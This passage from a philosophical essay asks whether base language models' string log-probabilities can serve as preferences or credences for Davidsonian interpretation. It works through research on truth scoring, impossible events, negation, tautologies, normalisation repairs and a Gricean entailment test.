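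The obvious remedy is to add up the probabilities of different wordings of the same answer. In another example from the paper, someone wants to submerge himself in water, and the options include "whirlpool bath" and "puddle". Suppose a model gives "bathtub" a probability of 0.5, "puddle" 0.05 and "whirlpool bath" 0.02. "Puddle" ranks above "whirlpool bath", but if we count "bathtub" as another wording of "whirlpool bath", that answer's total is 0.52, higher than the 0.05 for "puddle".

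In practice nobody has a complete list of wordings. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson et al., 2023) shows that a complete list is sometimes unnecessary. If "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, only 0.1 remains for all other strings. Even if they were all other words for a puddle, the puddle's total would be only 0.45. In general, the missing wordings can't change the winner if their total probability is smaller than the gap between the top two options.

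Holtzman and colleagues proposed a different correction, dividing an answer's probability after the question by its probability after a neutral phrase such as "the answer is:". Suppose "U.S. of A." has a probability of 0.001 after the question and 0.00001 after the neutral phrase, while "Canada" has 0.02 and 0.002. The question makes "U.S. of A." a hundred times more likely and "Canada" only ten times, so "U.S. of A." is chosen. With the largest GPT-3 model, this raised accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, from 33 to 58 per cent, but on an easier set of school science questions accuracy fell from 74 to 63 per cent. A possibly relevant side effect, noted by Wiegreffe and colleagues, is that the division penalises an answer that is right for many questions, because such an answer is already likely after the neutral phrase.

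They also found that competition between wordings explains only some of the errors. Listing the options in the prompt greatly raises the probability a model gives them, leaving little for other wordings. Yet doing so substantially lowered the accuracy of some base models, including a smaller version of GPT-3.

Whole sentences are harder to handle than short answers because a proposition can be phrased in many ways, and there is no clear rule for which phrasings to count. Wagner and Abend ask, for instance, how much of the probability of "probably heads" should be assigned to heads.

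### Why matched pairs do better

No log-probability cut-off can separate true sentences from false ones. The probabilities of all complete sentences in a given context can't add up to more than 1, so at most a thousand sentences can each have a probability of 0.001 or more. Likewise, only finitely many can reach any other positive probability, however small. There are infinitely many true sentences, so any false sentence with a nonzero probability is more likely than infinitely many true ones.

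Linguists face the same difficulty with grammar, and Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain why comparing closely matched sentences gets round it. They assume that a writer first has a message and then puts it into words, occasionally making a mistake. If mistakes are rare, the log-probabilities of a correct sentence and of a faulty version of it are roughly

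log p(correct) ≈ log p(message)

log p(faulty) ≈ log p(message) + log ε + constant,

where ε is the small probability of a mistake. The message may be commonplace or bizarre, but it contributes the same amount to both sentences and disappears when we subtract one from the other. What remains is the cost of the mistake.

If two sentences convey different messages, the one with the more likely message may get the higher probability even if it is ungrammatical. "Cordelia went to the store herself" is grammatical and "He went to the store herself" is not, but a model could well give the second a higher probability because far more sentences are about a man than about someone called Cordelia. Hu and colleagues argue that this would not show that the model had failed to learn the grammar.

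They tested this account on about 280,000 pairs of sentences in English and Chinese, using two base models for each language. The English models were GPT-2, a small, old model, and Llama-3-70B, which is several hundred times larger. As they predicted, when the correct sentence in a pair was likely, the faulty one tended to be likely too, and this correlation was weaker for pairs whose sentences differed more in meaning. Differences in log-probability within pairs also correlated with differences in how acceptable people found the sentences.

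The English models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in about 80 per cent of pairs. Hu and colleagues then pooled the sentences from all the pairs and measured how often a randomly chosen grammatical sentence would score above a randomly chosen ungrammatical one, where guessing would give 0.5. They tried raw log-probability and four versions adjusted for factors such as length and word frequency, and none exceeded 0.75. Averaging over the number of tokens helped somewhat.

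Some linguists doubt that string probabilities show knowledge of grammar at all. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) mentions that an artificial, "impossible" version of Italian was easier for a model to predict than real Italian. That dispute is about what models have learned. Matching is useful for comparing likelihood with truth because it removes some large influences unrelated to either grammar or truth.

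The argument applies only partly to truth. "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Sydney is the capital of Australia" have the same construction and topic and about the same length, so these factors contribute little to the difference in log-probability. The names still contribute, because people write about Sydney more. But the two sentences express different messages, since one is true and the other false. Subtracting one log-probability from the other therefore leaves the difference in how often writers express each message, which depends on what they believe and what they think is worth saying.

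This remainder reliably favours the grammatical sentence, because people make few grammatical mistakes whatever they are writing about. Whether it favours the true sentence depends on the subject. Writers rarely name the wrong capital, but they often repeat the proverb that lightning never strikes the same place twice, and this false sentence ranks above its true rival even though the two differ by only one word.

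### Possible and impossible events

A ranking that followed truth would at least put sentences about possible events above sentences about impossible ones. Kauf and colleagues reported in 2023 that models generally gave lower probabilities to sentences like "The laptop bought the teacher" than to sensible ones. But the sensible sentences in this comparison described typical events, so the models might have been responding to how typical the events were.

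Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, separated the two. They took sentences such as "The cure for the disease was discovered by the …" and varied the last word. A doctor is a typical discoverer, while a patient or a guest is possible but unusual. Medication and stamps can't discover anything, though medication fits the topic. They ran 35 base models on 154 English sets of this kind and counted how often the models gave the possible sentence a higher probability than the impossible one. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B, with the endings from this example.

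| Possible ending | Impossible ending | Share of pairs with the possible sentence ahead |
|---|---|---|
| doctor | stamp | 1.00 |
| doctor | medication | 0.98 |
| patient | stamp | 0.96 |
| patient | medication | 0.76 |
| guest | stamp | 0.79 |
| guest | medication | 0.31 |

When the impossible word fitted the topic and the possible word didn't, the model ranked the impossible sentence above the possible one more than two-thirds of the time. No model did better than chance on this comparison, and the models that could process Mandarin showed the same pattern on 57 Mandarin sets. Word frequency had a separate effect, with models doing better when the possible word was common and worse when the impossible word was common.

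Michaelov and colleagues followed ten models of the Pythia family, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, through their training. The models improved on the other comparisons but never rose above chance on this one, and if anything the larger ones got worse. These results may not hold for models released after 2024, or for other kinds of impossibility, since all the impossible sentences gave a lifeless thing a role that only a living one can fill. Still, the experiment shows that topic can affect a sentence's likelihood ranking more than whether the event it describes is possible.

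Two sentences can also differ in likelihood when neither is true. *Shades of Zero* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) compared descriptions of impossible events, such as chilling a drink using fire, with descriptions that make no sense, such as chilling a drink using yesterday. People rated both kinds as having almost no chance of happening, with no distinction between them. The log-probabilities of five models from the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families did distinguish them. These log-probabilities also separated probable events from improbable ones, and broadly agreed with people's ratings across all the categories. But if log-probability measured credence, the impossible and nonsensical descriptions should have received about the same values.

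### True and false statements

The most direct test is to score statements that are known to be true or false. *Truth in Contrast* (Srey, Lucas et al., 2026) did this with 48,680 short factual statements on six topics in eight languages, using 12 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, each in a base and a tuned version. In English, raw log-probability ranked a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one with a probability of 0.725. The average over all eight languages was 0.644, and dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens did not change it.

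So raw likelihood carries some information about truth, but not much. These statements probably also favour it, since each concerns the kind of single fact that reference works state outright. Likelihood would presumably do worse on a collection of proverbs, popular misconceptions and facts too obvious to mention.

Srey and colleagues improved on raw likelihood by keeping the statement the same and changing the context. They scored each statement once after words introducing a true statement and once after words introducing a false one, and subtracted the second log-probability from the first. Because the statement is identical in each matched pair, the effects of its length, topic and wording largely cancel. "Lightning never strikes twice" is familiar enough to be likely in either context, but it might be more likely after "Here is a common misconception", in which case it would count as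 false.

The method depends on models having learned which statements tend to appear in reliable texts and which in unreliable ones. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) offers a reason why they would. Among events in news articles that annotators had marked as certainly true or certainly false, the paper reports that about 2.1 per cent were false. When one event was false, the chance that another from the same article was also false roughly doubled, to about 4 per cent, so a model can predict text better by keeping track of whether an article has already contained a false event. This evidence is indirect because labels of this kind record whether an article presents an event as having happened. A truthful report that a strike did not take place can therefore count as containing a false event.

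The contrast raised the English score from 0.725 to 0.778 and the average over all languages from 0.644 to 0.689, which is about as good as asking the models directly whether each statement was true. Each context alone did worse, at 0.631 and 0.603. These averages include some very small models and some tuned models, which did worse than base models. Qwen-3.5-4B, a recent base model with 4 billion parameters, reached 0.879 in English.

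In Hindi and Thai, raw likelihood scored only 0.55 and 0.56, and the contrast scored 0.58 and 0.60. The statements were translated from English, so the same ones were true. The models had presumably learned from much less text in those languages.

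## Does a raw likelihood ranking satisfy the conditions Davidson's method needs?

Davidson's interpreter needs a ranking in which a sentence and its negation never both rank above a tautology, a disjunction of incompatible sentences ranks between its parts, and logically equivalent sentences tie. If we treat a higher log-probability as a stronger preference for a sentence's truth, a base model's ranking fails all three conditions. A better model would fail them too, because it would still assign probabilities to strings of text.

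### Strings compete, propositions overlap

Only one string can be the next sentence, so a model's probabilities for all possible strings sum to 1. If the next sentence is "It is raining.", it is neither "It is not raining." nor "It is raining or it is not raining.", and any probability that one of these gains has to come from other strings. But several sentences can be true at once. If "It is raining." is true, so is "It is raining or it is not raining.", so whatever credence a person gives the first also counts towards the second.

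Asher and Bhar (2024), in *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them*, trace logical mistakes in language models to the fact that the models assign probabilities to strings. They point out that an ideal reasoner assigns probabilities to propositions, which are what sentences express, so two strings that express the same proposition get the same probability.

Whether two strings compete for probability depends on whether we count their endings. Without its full stop, "It is raining" has a probability that includes the probability of "It is raining or it is not raining". *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (2026), a paper on measuring how predictable text is, calls this a prefix probability. With full stops, the two strings compete because neither one's probability includes the other's. From here on, log-probabilities are for complete sentences with their full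 stops, except in remarks about prefixes.

### Rain, no rain and a tautology

Suppose a model gives three sentences these invented log-probabilities in some context.

| Sentence | Log-probability | Measured from the tautology |
|---|---|---|
| "It is raining" | −12 | 13 |
| "It is not raining" | −14 | 11 |
| "It is raining or it is not raining" | −25 | 0 |

The tautology comes last because it is long and because people rarely have a reason to write it. It marks the neutral point, 0, so the other two sentences have desirabilities of 13 and 11, and Davidson's method forbids both from being positive. The formula for the probability of rain gives

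prob(rain) = −11 / (13 − 11) = −5.5.

The formula gives a credence of −5.5 for rain and 6.5 for no rain. The formula ensures that the two add up to 1, but a credence must be between 0 and 1.

Different numbers in the same order would still not give a value from 0 to 1. When both desirabilities are positive, the formula gives a negative value if rain has the higher one and a value above 1 if rain has the lower one. If they tie, the formula divides by zero.

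Moving the neutral point away from the tautology can give sensible probabilities for some sentences, but no single point works for all of them. If the neutral point is −13, rain has a desirability of 1 and no rain −1, so the probability of rain is 0.5. At −12.5 it would be 0.75, and the ranking gives no reason to choose one point over the other. To see why no point works for every sentence, take any sentence and its negation, and let m be the model's probability for the less likely one. A neutral point that does not leave both on the same side must be at m or higher. As the previous section explained, at most 1/m complete sentences can have a probability of m or more. There are infinitely many sentences, so some other sentence and its negation both fall below m, and therefore below the neutral point.

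A likelihood ranking therefore cannot satisfy the rule for all sentences, wherever we put the neutral point. A sentence and its negation typically both rank above the tautology, as in the rain example, but not always. "You either have it or you don't" is a tautology and a popular saying, and a model will probably rank it above both "The vicar owns a kayak" and "The vicar does not own a kayak". The method also forbids ranking a sentence and its negation both below a tautology.

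### Disjunctions, equivalents and the missing stroke

If a shop opens only once a day, "The shop opens at nine" and "The shop opens at ten" cannot both be true. The desirability axiom requires "The shop opens at nine or the shop opens at ten" to rank between them, or level with them if they tie. A model will usually rank the "or" sentence below both, because it is longer and because a writer who knows the opening time states it.

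This failure is also typical. "It's now or never." is a familiar sentence, while "It's now." and "It's never." are both odd on their own, so the disjunction probably ranks above both of its parts. If we leave out the full stops and treat the strings as prefixes, the order may well reverse, because many sentences begin with "It's now" or "It's never". As a prefix, "s or t" can never rank above s, since every text that begins with "s or t" also begins with s. The same is true of "s and t", so this rule doesn't depend on what "or" means.

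A likelihood ranking can't rank all logically equivalent sentences equally. "It is raining" is equivalent to "It is not the case that it is not the case that it is raining", and we can keep adding pairs of negations indefinitely. If all these sentences had the same positive probability, the total would exceed 1. Asher and Bhar use a similar argument to prove that a model must give different values to some equivalent expressions. In practice, probability falls very quickly as the sentences get longer.

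The search for the Sheffer stroke fails for the same reason. Suppose the training text is in a language with a word "ko" that means "not both", and let s be "The well is dry". Both s and "s ko s" have positive probability, because softmax never gives a token a probability of zero. There are infinitely many sentences t, and each yields a different compound "t ko (t ko t)", so for some t the compound is less probable than both s and "s ko s". Both then rank above the supposed tautology, and "ko" fails the test.

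The argument doesn't depend on what "ko" means, so every connective fails, including the right one. (A real model can process only texts up to some length, but for an ordinary s, far more than 1/m sentences fit within that length.) An interpreter who had only the ranking therefore couldn't identify "not", and so couldn't go on to use the probability formula. We could use it in the rain example only because we already understand English.

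### Likelihoods as credences

A likelihood ranking might still be useful to Davidson's interpreter if it recorded how strongly the model believes each sentence, since the interpreter wants to find credences, among other things. In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012) list the conditions a function must meet to measure degrees of belief in sentences. It must give every logically valid sentence a value of 1, and if s and t can't both be true, it must give "s or t" the sum of their values. It follows that a sentence and its negation add up to 1, that equivalent sentences get the same value, and that no sentence has a higher value than one it implies.

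These conditions are not the same as those for preferences, as the table shows.

| | Ranking by preference | Ranking by credence | Likelihood ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sentence and its negation, compared with a tautology | Not both above and not both below | Neither above | Usually both above |
| "s or t", if s and t exclude each other | Between s and t, or level with them | At or above both | Usually below both |
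| Equivalent sentences | Tie | Tie | Cannot all tie |
| Tautologies | Tie at the neutral point | Tie at the top | Long ones sink |

Even a perfect record of credences would fail Davidson's test for preferences. If a person has a credence of 0.7 in rain and 0.3 in no rain, their credence in the tautology is 1, so both sentences rank below it. A correction that makes likelihoods behave more like credences can therefore make them less suitable as preferences.

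As credences, the rain figures are far out. Converted back from logarithms, the probabilities of "It is raining" and "It is not raining" add up to about 7 in a million, and the tautology gets about 1 in 72 billion. Asher and Bhar note that anyone who bet on such values would bet disastrously. At these prices, a bookmaker would sell one bet that pays £1 if it rains and another that pays £1 if it doesn't, both together for less than a thousandth of a penny, and would be certain to lose almost the whole pound. (Models come much closer to the rule for negations when someone asks them whether a sentence is true: *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports violations of between 0.064 and 0.293 for such answers.)

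Asher and Bhar prove that the mismatch is unavoidable. The probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to less than 1 whenever any other string has some probability. Logical truths can't all have a probability of 1, because two alternative strings can't both be certain to come next. Asher and Bhar conclude that models are bound to make logical errors, and that an error is certain in a long enough chain of reasoning, since every step lowers the probability of the chain.

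The proof is sound, but this last conclusion doesn't follow from it. Suppose a model can word each step in two valid ways and chooses each with a probability of one half. After 20 steps, any particular chain has a probability of about one in a million, yet every chain the model can produce is valid. Real models do give invalid steps some probability, so errors accumulate in long chains, at a rate that depends on what the model has learned. A low string probability indicates doubt about a conclusion only if string probabilities are credences, and the proof gives good reason to think they aren't.

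### Three repairs

Researchers who score multiple-choice tests by log-probability have long corrected the raw figures. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) compares two such corrections. One divides the score by the answer's length. The other, a version of the correction Holtzman and colleagues proposed, subtracts the answer's out-of-context score, because dividing probabilities is the same as subtracting their logarithms. The table applies both to the rain example, with invented out-of-context scores of −17, −20 and −27.

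| | Raw | Per word | Raw minus out-of-context |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It is raining" | −12 | −4 | 5 |
| "It is not raining" | −14 | −3.5 | 6 |
| "It is raining or it is not raining" | −25 | −3.125 | 2 |
| The formula's "probability" of rain | −5.5 | −0.75 | 4 |

Dividing by length removes the automatic penalty for extra words, and the tautology rises from last place to first. Dividing by the number of characters, as Qian and colleagues do, gives the same order. Rain and no rain both now rank below the tautology, so the ranking still breaks Davidson's rule, and the formula still gives an impossible value. A tautology belongs first in a ranking of credences, but dividing by length helps a contradiction just as much. If "It is raining and it is not raining" has a raw score of −26, its score per word is −3.25, which is higher than the score of either sentence in it.

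With length normalisation, the score of "s or t" is an average over all its words, so it tends to fall between the scores of s and t. This assumes that the second half is about as predictable after the first as it would be alone. In the rain example it is more predictable, because it repeats words. The desirability axiom also requires an average, but weighted by the probabilities of s and t rather than by their lengths. The score of "s and t" would also fall between those of s and t. Equivalent sentences could now tie, because scores per word don't have to add up to a fixed total, but nothing guarantees that they will.

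Holtzman and colleagues suggest that dividing by length may work partly as a rough substitute for subtracting the out-of-context score. If most tokens are about equally common, the number of tokens in a sentence roughly indicates how likely it is out of context.

The subtraction measures how much the context raises a sentence's likelihood. With real credences, such a measure would pass Davidson's test. Evidence leaves the credence of a tautology at 1, and it can't make both rain and no rain more credible. If we ranked sentences by the ratio of new credence to old, a sentence and its negation would never both rank above a tautology or both rank below it. The ratio for a disjunction of incompatible sentences would be the average of their ratios, weighted by their old credences, as the desirability axiom requires.

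The test fails for strings because a string's likelihood depends on its topic. A question about the weather makes nearly every sentence about the weather more likely and sentences about football less likely. These gains and losses must balance across all strings, but they need not balance between a sentence and its negation. In the example, the question raises the probabilities of both the rain sentence and its negation by more than it raises the probability of the tautology.

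However, the subtraction can bring the scores of different wordings closer together. Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-3 score reasons why a bar closed. "It was 3 AM" had a log-probability of about −16 and a variant with "3:30 AM" about −20, although the two reasons are equally good. When they reversed the order and scored "the bar closed" after each of the two times, both scores were about −12. In theory, the subtraction has the same effect as reversing the order, because x raises the probability of y by the same factor as y raises the probability of x.

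The results are no longer probabilities because, as Qian and colleagues point out, they can exceed 1 when converted back from logarithms. A difference of 5, for example, becomes 148. The results also depend on the choice of neutral context. *Consistency Without Alignment* (2026), which compares models' choices among listed options, had to drop a neutral prompt that left out the list because the out-of-context scores varied with the number of options. It reports that three scoring rules all picked the same option only 58.0 per cent of the time in one case and 63.4 per cent in another. An interpreter would need a reason to trust one rule over the others, and Davidson's conditions don't supply one if every rule breaks them.

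The remaining repair is to add up the probabilities of all the strings that express the same proposition. With a complete list of these strings, equivalent sentences would tie by definition, but the ranking would still fail the other conditions. The total for a message, in Hu and colleagues' sense, is the probability that somebody expresses it, not the probability that it is true. Suppose the totals are 0.004 for rain, 0.001 for no rain and 0.0001 for all tautologies together. Rain and no rain both still rank above the tautologies, and their totals add up to 0.005 rather than 1.

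We can make the two likelihoods add up to 1 by dividing each by their sum, which gives rain 0.8 and no rain 0.2. The rule for disjunctions now fails, although this looks like a reasonable pair of credences. People say which platform a train leaves from much more often than they say which platforms it doesn't leave from. Suppose a station has ten platforms, and for each of them the affirmative sentence is four times as likely as its negation. Each affirmative sentence then gets a probability of 0.8. Since the ten sentences exclude one another, their probabilities should add up to at most 1, but they add up to 8.

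Asher and Bhar propose a more direct remedy, setting the probability of a negated sentence to 1 minus that of the plain one. They designed it for tasks in which the model's answer is typically a single token, and report that it raised accuracy by 13 per cent on one set of inference problems with negation and by 91 per cent on another. It does not work for the raw likelihoods of whole sentences. In the example, "It is raining" has a probability of about 0.000006, so "It is not raining" would get 0.999994. Starting from "It is not raining" instead would make rain nearly certain.

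### Human inconsistency

People break the rules of decision theory too. Davidson imagines someone who can rent a large house for $1,000 a month, a medium one for $800 or a small one for $600. He prefers the large house to the medium one, and the medium one to the small one, because each step up in size costs only a little more. But he prefers the small house to the large one, because $400 more is too much. No ranking can represent these preferences. Rabinowicz mentions the objection that the conditions may be too strict for anyone to obey in full. Davidson concedes that the formal theory has no room for inconsistency, and that an interpreter therefore has to make allowances when applying it to people.

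Davidson thinks we can make sense of an inconsistency only against a background of attitudes that mostly fit together. The man looking for a house has such a background, since he likes space and dislikes paying for it, which explains each of his choices. On this view, we can't make the same allowances for a model. Its likelihood ranking, read as a ranking of preferences, has no such background, because nearly every ordinary sentence breaks the rules when we compare it and its negation with a long tautology.

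The violations would remain even if the writers' beliefs and preferences conformed perfectly to Jeffrey's theory and a base model matched their texts perfectly. The writers would still seldom have a reason to write that it is raining or it is not raining, so the model would give that sentence a very low probability, which would be a correct estimate of how often they write it. If a procedure for ranking rods by length put two rods laid end to end below each rod on its own, we would conclude that it was measuring something other than length. We should likewise conclude that log-probability measures something other than preference or credence.

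Models make errors with negation. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) compares plain prompts with negated ones, each with a right and a wrong next word. After "A robin is not a", "fish" should be more likely than "bird". Most models were nearly perfect on the plain prompts, but all of them did significantly worse on the negated ones. A separate measure showed that the models responded to the negation internally, even when their output did not reflect it. A better model would make fewer of these errors, but it would still rank both "It is raining" and "It is not raining" above "It is raining or it is not raining".

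## Can meaning be recovered from likelihoods without treating them as preferences?

People choose sentences partly for what they mean, and a base model estimates which sentences people write. An interpreter could therefore treat log-probabilities as evidence of people's choices and infer meanings from them, without assuming that the model prefers anything. William Merrill, Alex Warstadt and Tal Linzen proved in 2022 that this can work in principle for entailment. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Their proof assumes that writers are informative and avoid redundancy. Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tested the method on natural sentences and found that it usually detected entailment better with its sign reversed.

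### Speakers who waste no words

The assumption about writers comes from the British philosopher Paul Grice, who proposed in 1975 that people in conversation follow certain maxims. They say as much as the listener needs and no more, say only what they believe and have evidence for, keep to the point, and are clear and brief. A Gricean speaker is a mathematical model of someone who does this. Having said x, a Gricean speaker with beliefs w goes on to say y with a probability proportional to

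exp(i(y | x, w) − c(y)).

Here i(y | x, w) is the information that y gives a listener who has already heard x, and c(y) is the effort of saying y, which is greater for long or complicated sentences. One more unit of information multiplies a sentence's probability relative to the alternatives by about 2.7, and one more unit of effort divides it by the same amount. A sentence the speaker thinks is false would misinform the listener, so its information is negative. The speaker can also stop, which conveys nothing and takes little effort.

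Suppose the speaker has just said "I have two cats". Adding "I have a cat" would tell the listener nothing new, if "a cat" means at least one, and neither would stopping. The odds between the two therefore depend only on their costs. The interpreter doesn't know the costs, but can find the same odds in another place, after "I have a cat", where saying "I have a cat" again would also add nothing. If the two odds are equal, "I have a cat" is as redundant after "I have two cats" as it is after itself. The test compares them by subtraction:

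score = log p(xy) − log p(x, end) − log p(yy) + log p(y, end).

In this formula, p(xy) is the probability that a text begins with x followed by y, and p(x, end) is the probability that it consists of x alone. A score of zero indicates that x entails y. The table shows three worked cases, using invented costs of 4 for any sentence and 1 for stopping.

| x | y | Log odds of y against stopping, after x | The same, after y | Score |
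|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I have two cats" | "I have a cat" | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| "I have a cat" | "I have two cats" | −1.7 | −3 | 1.3 |
| "I have two cats" | "I do not have a cat" | extremely low | −3 | extremely low |

In the second row, "I have two cats" conveys 2 units of information if the speaker has two cats, and a speaker with one cat never says it. The score is −1.7 if half the speakers who say "I have a cat" and then stop have two. If only about one in seven did, the score would be zero, even though having one cat doesn't entail having two. The proportion could easily be that low, because a Gricean speaker with two cats would normally have said so. Merrill and colleagues mention a published correction to the proof, under which a zero score can also come from two nearly contradictory sentences.

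Stopping plays the same role here as a tautology does in Davidson's ranking, because neither conveys any information. The test also subtracts the effort of saying y, so length doesn't distort the comparison the way it did with raw likelihoods.

### The sign comes out reversed

Merrill and colleagues applied the test to four datasets of sentence pairs, RTE, MNLI, WaNLI and ANLI, in which each pair is labeled for whether the first sentence entails the second. The datasets range in size from about 2,500 to about 393,000 pairs. The models, released between 2019 and 2023, ranged from the small version of GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, to Llama-2 70B.

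The scores separated entailed pairs from the rest better than chance, and better than a comparison based only on length. But entailed pairs tended to score higher, whereas the theory predicts higher scores for pairs in which the second sentence adds something new. The reversed test, which treats a higher score as a sign of entailment, worked better in models that were better at predicting text. In one model, Pythia-12B, it also improved during training, with a sharp rise on three of the four collections after about a billion tokens.

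Part of the reversal is expected, because the labels count contradictions as "not entailed" and the theory itself predicts very low scores for them. Merrill and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without contradictions, and the overall pattern remained. Shared topic may also have contributed, because a sentence entailed by another is usually about the same thing, and the test does not control for topic.

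They also built smaller sets of sentences, each for one kind of construction.

| Construction | First sentence | Entailed | Not entailed | Sign that worked better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connectives | I saw James | I saw James or Olivia | I saw James and Olivia | Original |
| Numbers | At least two of the crops failed | At least one of the crops failed | At least three of the crops failed | Mostly original |
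| Quantifiers | All of the crops failed | Some of the crops failed | None of the crops failed | Reversed |
| Datives | Liam baked Noah a cake | Liam baked a cake | Liam baked Noah | Reversed |
| Passives | Olivia saw Mia | Mia was seen | Olivia was seen | Reversed |

The quantifier result is weak evidence against the theory, because "None of the crops failed" contradicts the first sentence and should score low anyway. "Liam baked Noah" should also score low, since hardly any speaker would believe it. The theory fails most clearly on the passives. After "Olivia saw Mia", "Olivia was seen" could add new information and "Mia was seen" is redundant, yet "Mia was seen" scored higher.

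### Why writers repeat themselves

Merrill and colleagues measured how often people write redundant sentences, using six-sentence passages from books, Wikipedia, news, restaurant reviews and an online question-and-answer site. They used two programs to detect whether the first five sentences entailed the sixth, then checked by hand the cases that both programs flagged. The share of entailed sentences ranged from 0.24 per cent in Wikipedia to 1.88 per cent in one of the two news collections.

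Gricean speakers would produce far fewer redundant sentences than these shares show. A typical sentence has at least 30 characters, and Claude Shannon estimated that each character carries at least 0.4 units of information. If a speaker could always choose a sentence of the same length that conveyed 10 units, a redundant sentence would be at most e⁻¹⁰ (about 1/22,000) times as likely as that alternative. The observed rates are roughly 50 to 400 times higher.

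About 44 per cent of the redundant sentences repeated something, often for emphasis, as when an angry reviewer insisted that the fruit in his beer was "Not an orange- a lemon." Another 36 per cent were summaries or conclusions. For example, one reviewer made several complaints about the oysters and then said they were fairly disappointing.

The corpus study shows that the assumption about writers is false, but it doesn't by itself explain the reversal. Even in the news collection, only 2 per cent of sentences were entailed by what came before. An entailed sentence can still be more likely than any particular alternative, because a huge number of alternatives share the remaining probability. It remains unclear which kinds of redundancy would make an entailed sentence more likely in this way.

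One possible explanation is that speakers repeat themselves in case the listener misses something. If so, repeating x several times before y should remove the effect, since nobody is likely to miss a sentence five times. Merrill and colleagues tried five repetitions, and the reversed test worked even better. Adding blank spaces instead of repetitions produced a similar improvement, so the extra tokens probably just gave the models more computation.

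They prefer an account based on explanation. A conclusion is easier to follow after the reasons for it, so the cost of y may depend on x. Let Δ(x, y) be the amount by which hearing x lowers the cost of y. The score then becomes

original score + Δ(x, y) − Δ(y, y).

If x prepares the listener well for y, Δ(x, y) may be large enough to push entailed pairs above the others. If so, irrelevant material between x and y should lower the score. One test put sentences about where other people live between "Olivia lives in Paris" and "Olivia lives in France". The extra sentences lowered the score in the largest models, but results for the smaller ones were mixed. The account is plausible, but nobody has measured Δ independently, and if Δ can be chosen freely, the account could fit a score of either sign. Merrill and colleagues also allow that the models' errors in estimating probabilities might have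 caused the reversal.

More recent work suggests that Grice was right about some settings. In *Are BabyLMs Deaf to Gricean Maxims?*, Askari, Zarrieß and colleagues (2025) compared log-probabilities per token for two answers to the same question. Asked about a best friend, for example, one speaker names John and says he goes to the same school, while another names Peter and says he wears clothes. OLMo-1B, a model trained on 3 trillion tokens, gave the informative answer the higher score in 83 per cent of such items. Models trained on fewer than 10 million tokens averaged 47 per cent, and those trained on fewer than 100 million averaged 59. Eight children aged about six or seven had scored 78 per cent on the original version of the task. People seem to avoid redundancy more when answering a question than when building up an argument or a complaint, and a model needs a great deal of text to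 learn this pattern.

### Connectives and the wrong translation

The original test worked on connectives, and Davidson's interpreter also begins with them, by searching for "not both". A reliable entailment test could replace that search. "s or t" follows from s and from t, and entails everything that s and t both entail. "s and t" entails both s and t, and follows from anything else that does. If the interpreter can also recognise contradictions by their very low scores, "not s" is the sentence that contradicts s and follows from every other sentence that contradicts s. Identifying connectives this way doesn't require anyone to prefer one sentence to another.

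The evidence so far covers only a small part of this. The 1,800 connective pairs compare "or" with "and" after a simple sentence, and include no negations. Merrill and colleagues suggest that the original sign worked on these pairs because the second sentence mentions somebody new. A listener who hears "I saw James" doesn't expect to hear about Olivia, so Δ is small. If they are right, the sign might reverse when the interpreter checks whether "I saw James and Olivia" entails "I saw James", because the second sentence then mentions nobody new.

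The assumption that writers are Gricean plays the same role here as the assumption of rationality does for Davidson, and a mistake in it can reverse the results. An interpreter who knows no English might apply the original test to an English model. Judging by the scores, "Olivia saw Mia" would seem to entail "Olivia was seen" but not "Mia was seen", so the interpreter might decide that "was seen" means "saw someone". Reversing the sign everywhere would correct that mistake, but "I saw James" would then seem to entail "I saw James and Olivia", and the interpreter would take "and" to mean "or".

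Merrill and colleagues could see that the sign was wrong because people had labelled the pairs. A radical interpreter has no labels, but could use the fact that entailment is transitive, so that if x entails y and y entails z, then x entails z. Failure to entail is not transitive. For example, "It is raining" doesn't entail "It is Tuesday", which doesn't entail "Water is falling from the sky", but the first sentence does entail the third. The interpreter could try both signs and keep the one that makes the results transitive, much as Davidson's interpreter tries out candidates for "not both". This would be hard with scores that separate the pairs so imperfectly, and harder if the right sign changes from one construction to another.

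Good results wouldn't necessarily show that the assumption about speakers was right. *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression* (2026) had language models infer what speakers were implying by looking for the best explanation of their behaviour, given a set of assumptions. Using Grice's maxims as the assumptions matched people's interpretations best overall. But for individual language models, a set of "intuitive" assumptions did about as well, and with one small Llama model, so did using no assumptions.

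### Whose entailments are they?

In the derivation, p is the probability that a population of speakers with various beliefs produces a given text. A language model is useful because it estimates p for sentences too rare to count. The entailments that the test recovers therefore belong to the writers' language, and Merrill and colleagues use them as data for testing theories of how people talk. This does not settle whether the model itself means anything by its sentences. A later section considers who the interpreted speaker is.

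*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, a 2024 survey of the debate, distinguishes an expression's linguistic meaning, which is stable, from speaker meaning, which is what someone intends to communicate by using the expression on a particular occasion. "I have two cats" has the same linguistic meaning whether the speaker is boasting or apologising for cat hair. The entailment test averages over speakers, so at best it recovers linguistic meaning.

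Recovering entailments from likelihoods captures only the logical side of linguistic meaning. If we swapped "cat" and "dog" throughout English, "I have two dogs" would still entail "I have a dog", and every other entailment would survive in the same way. So even a perfect list of entailments couldn't show which word refers to cats. To work that out, an interpreter would also need to see what is going on around the speaker.

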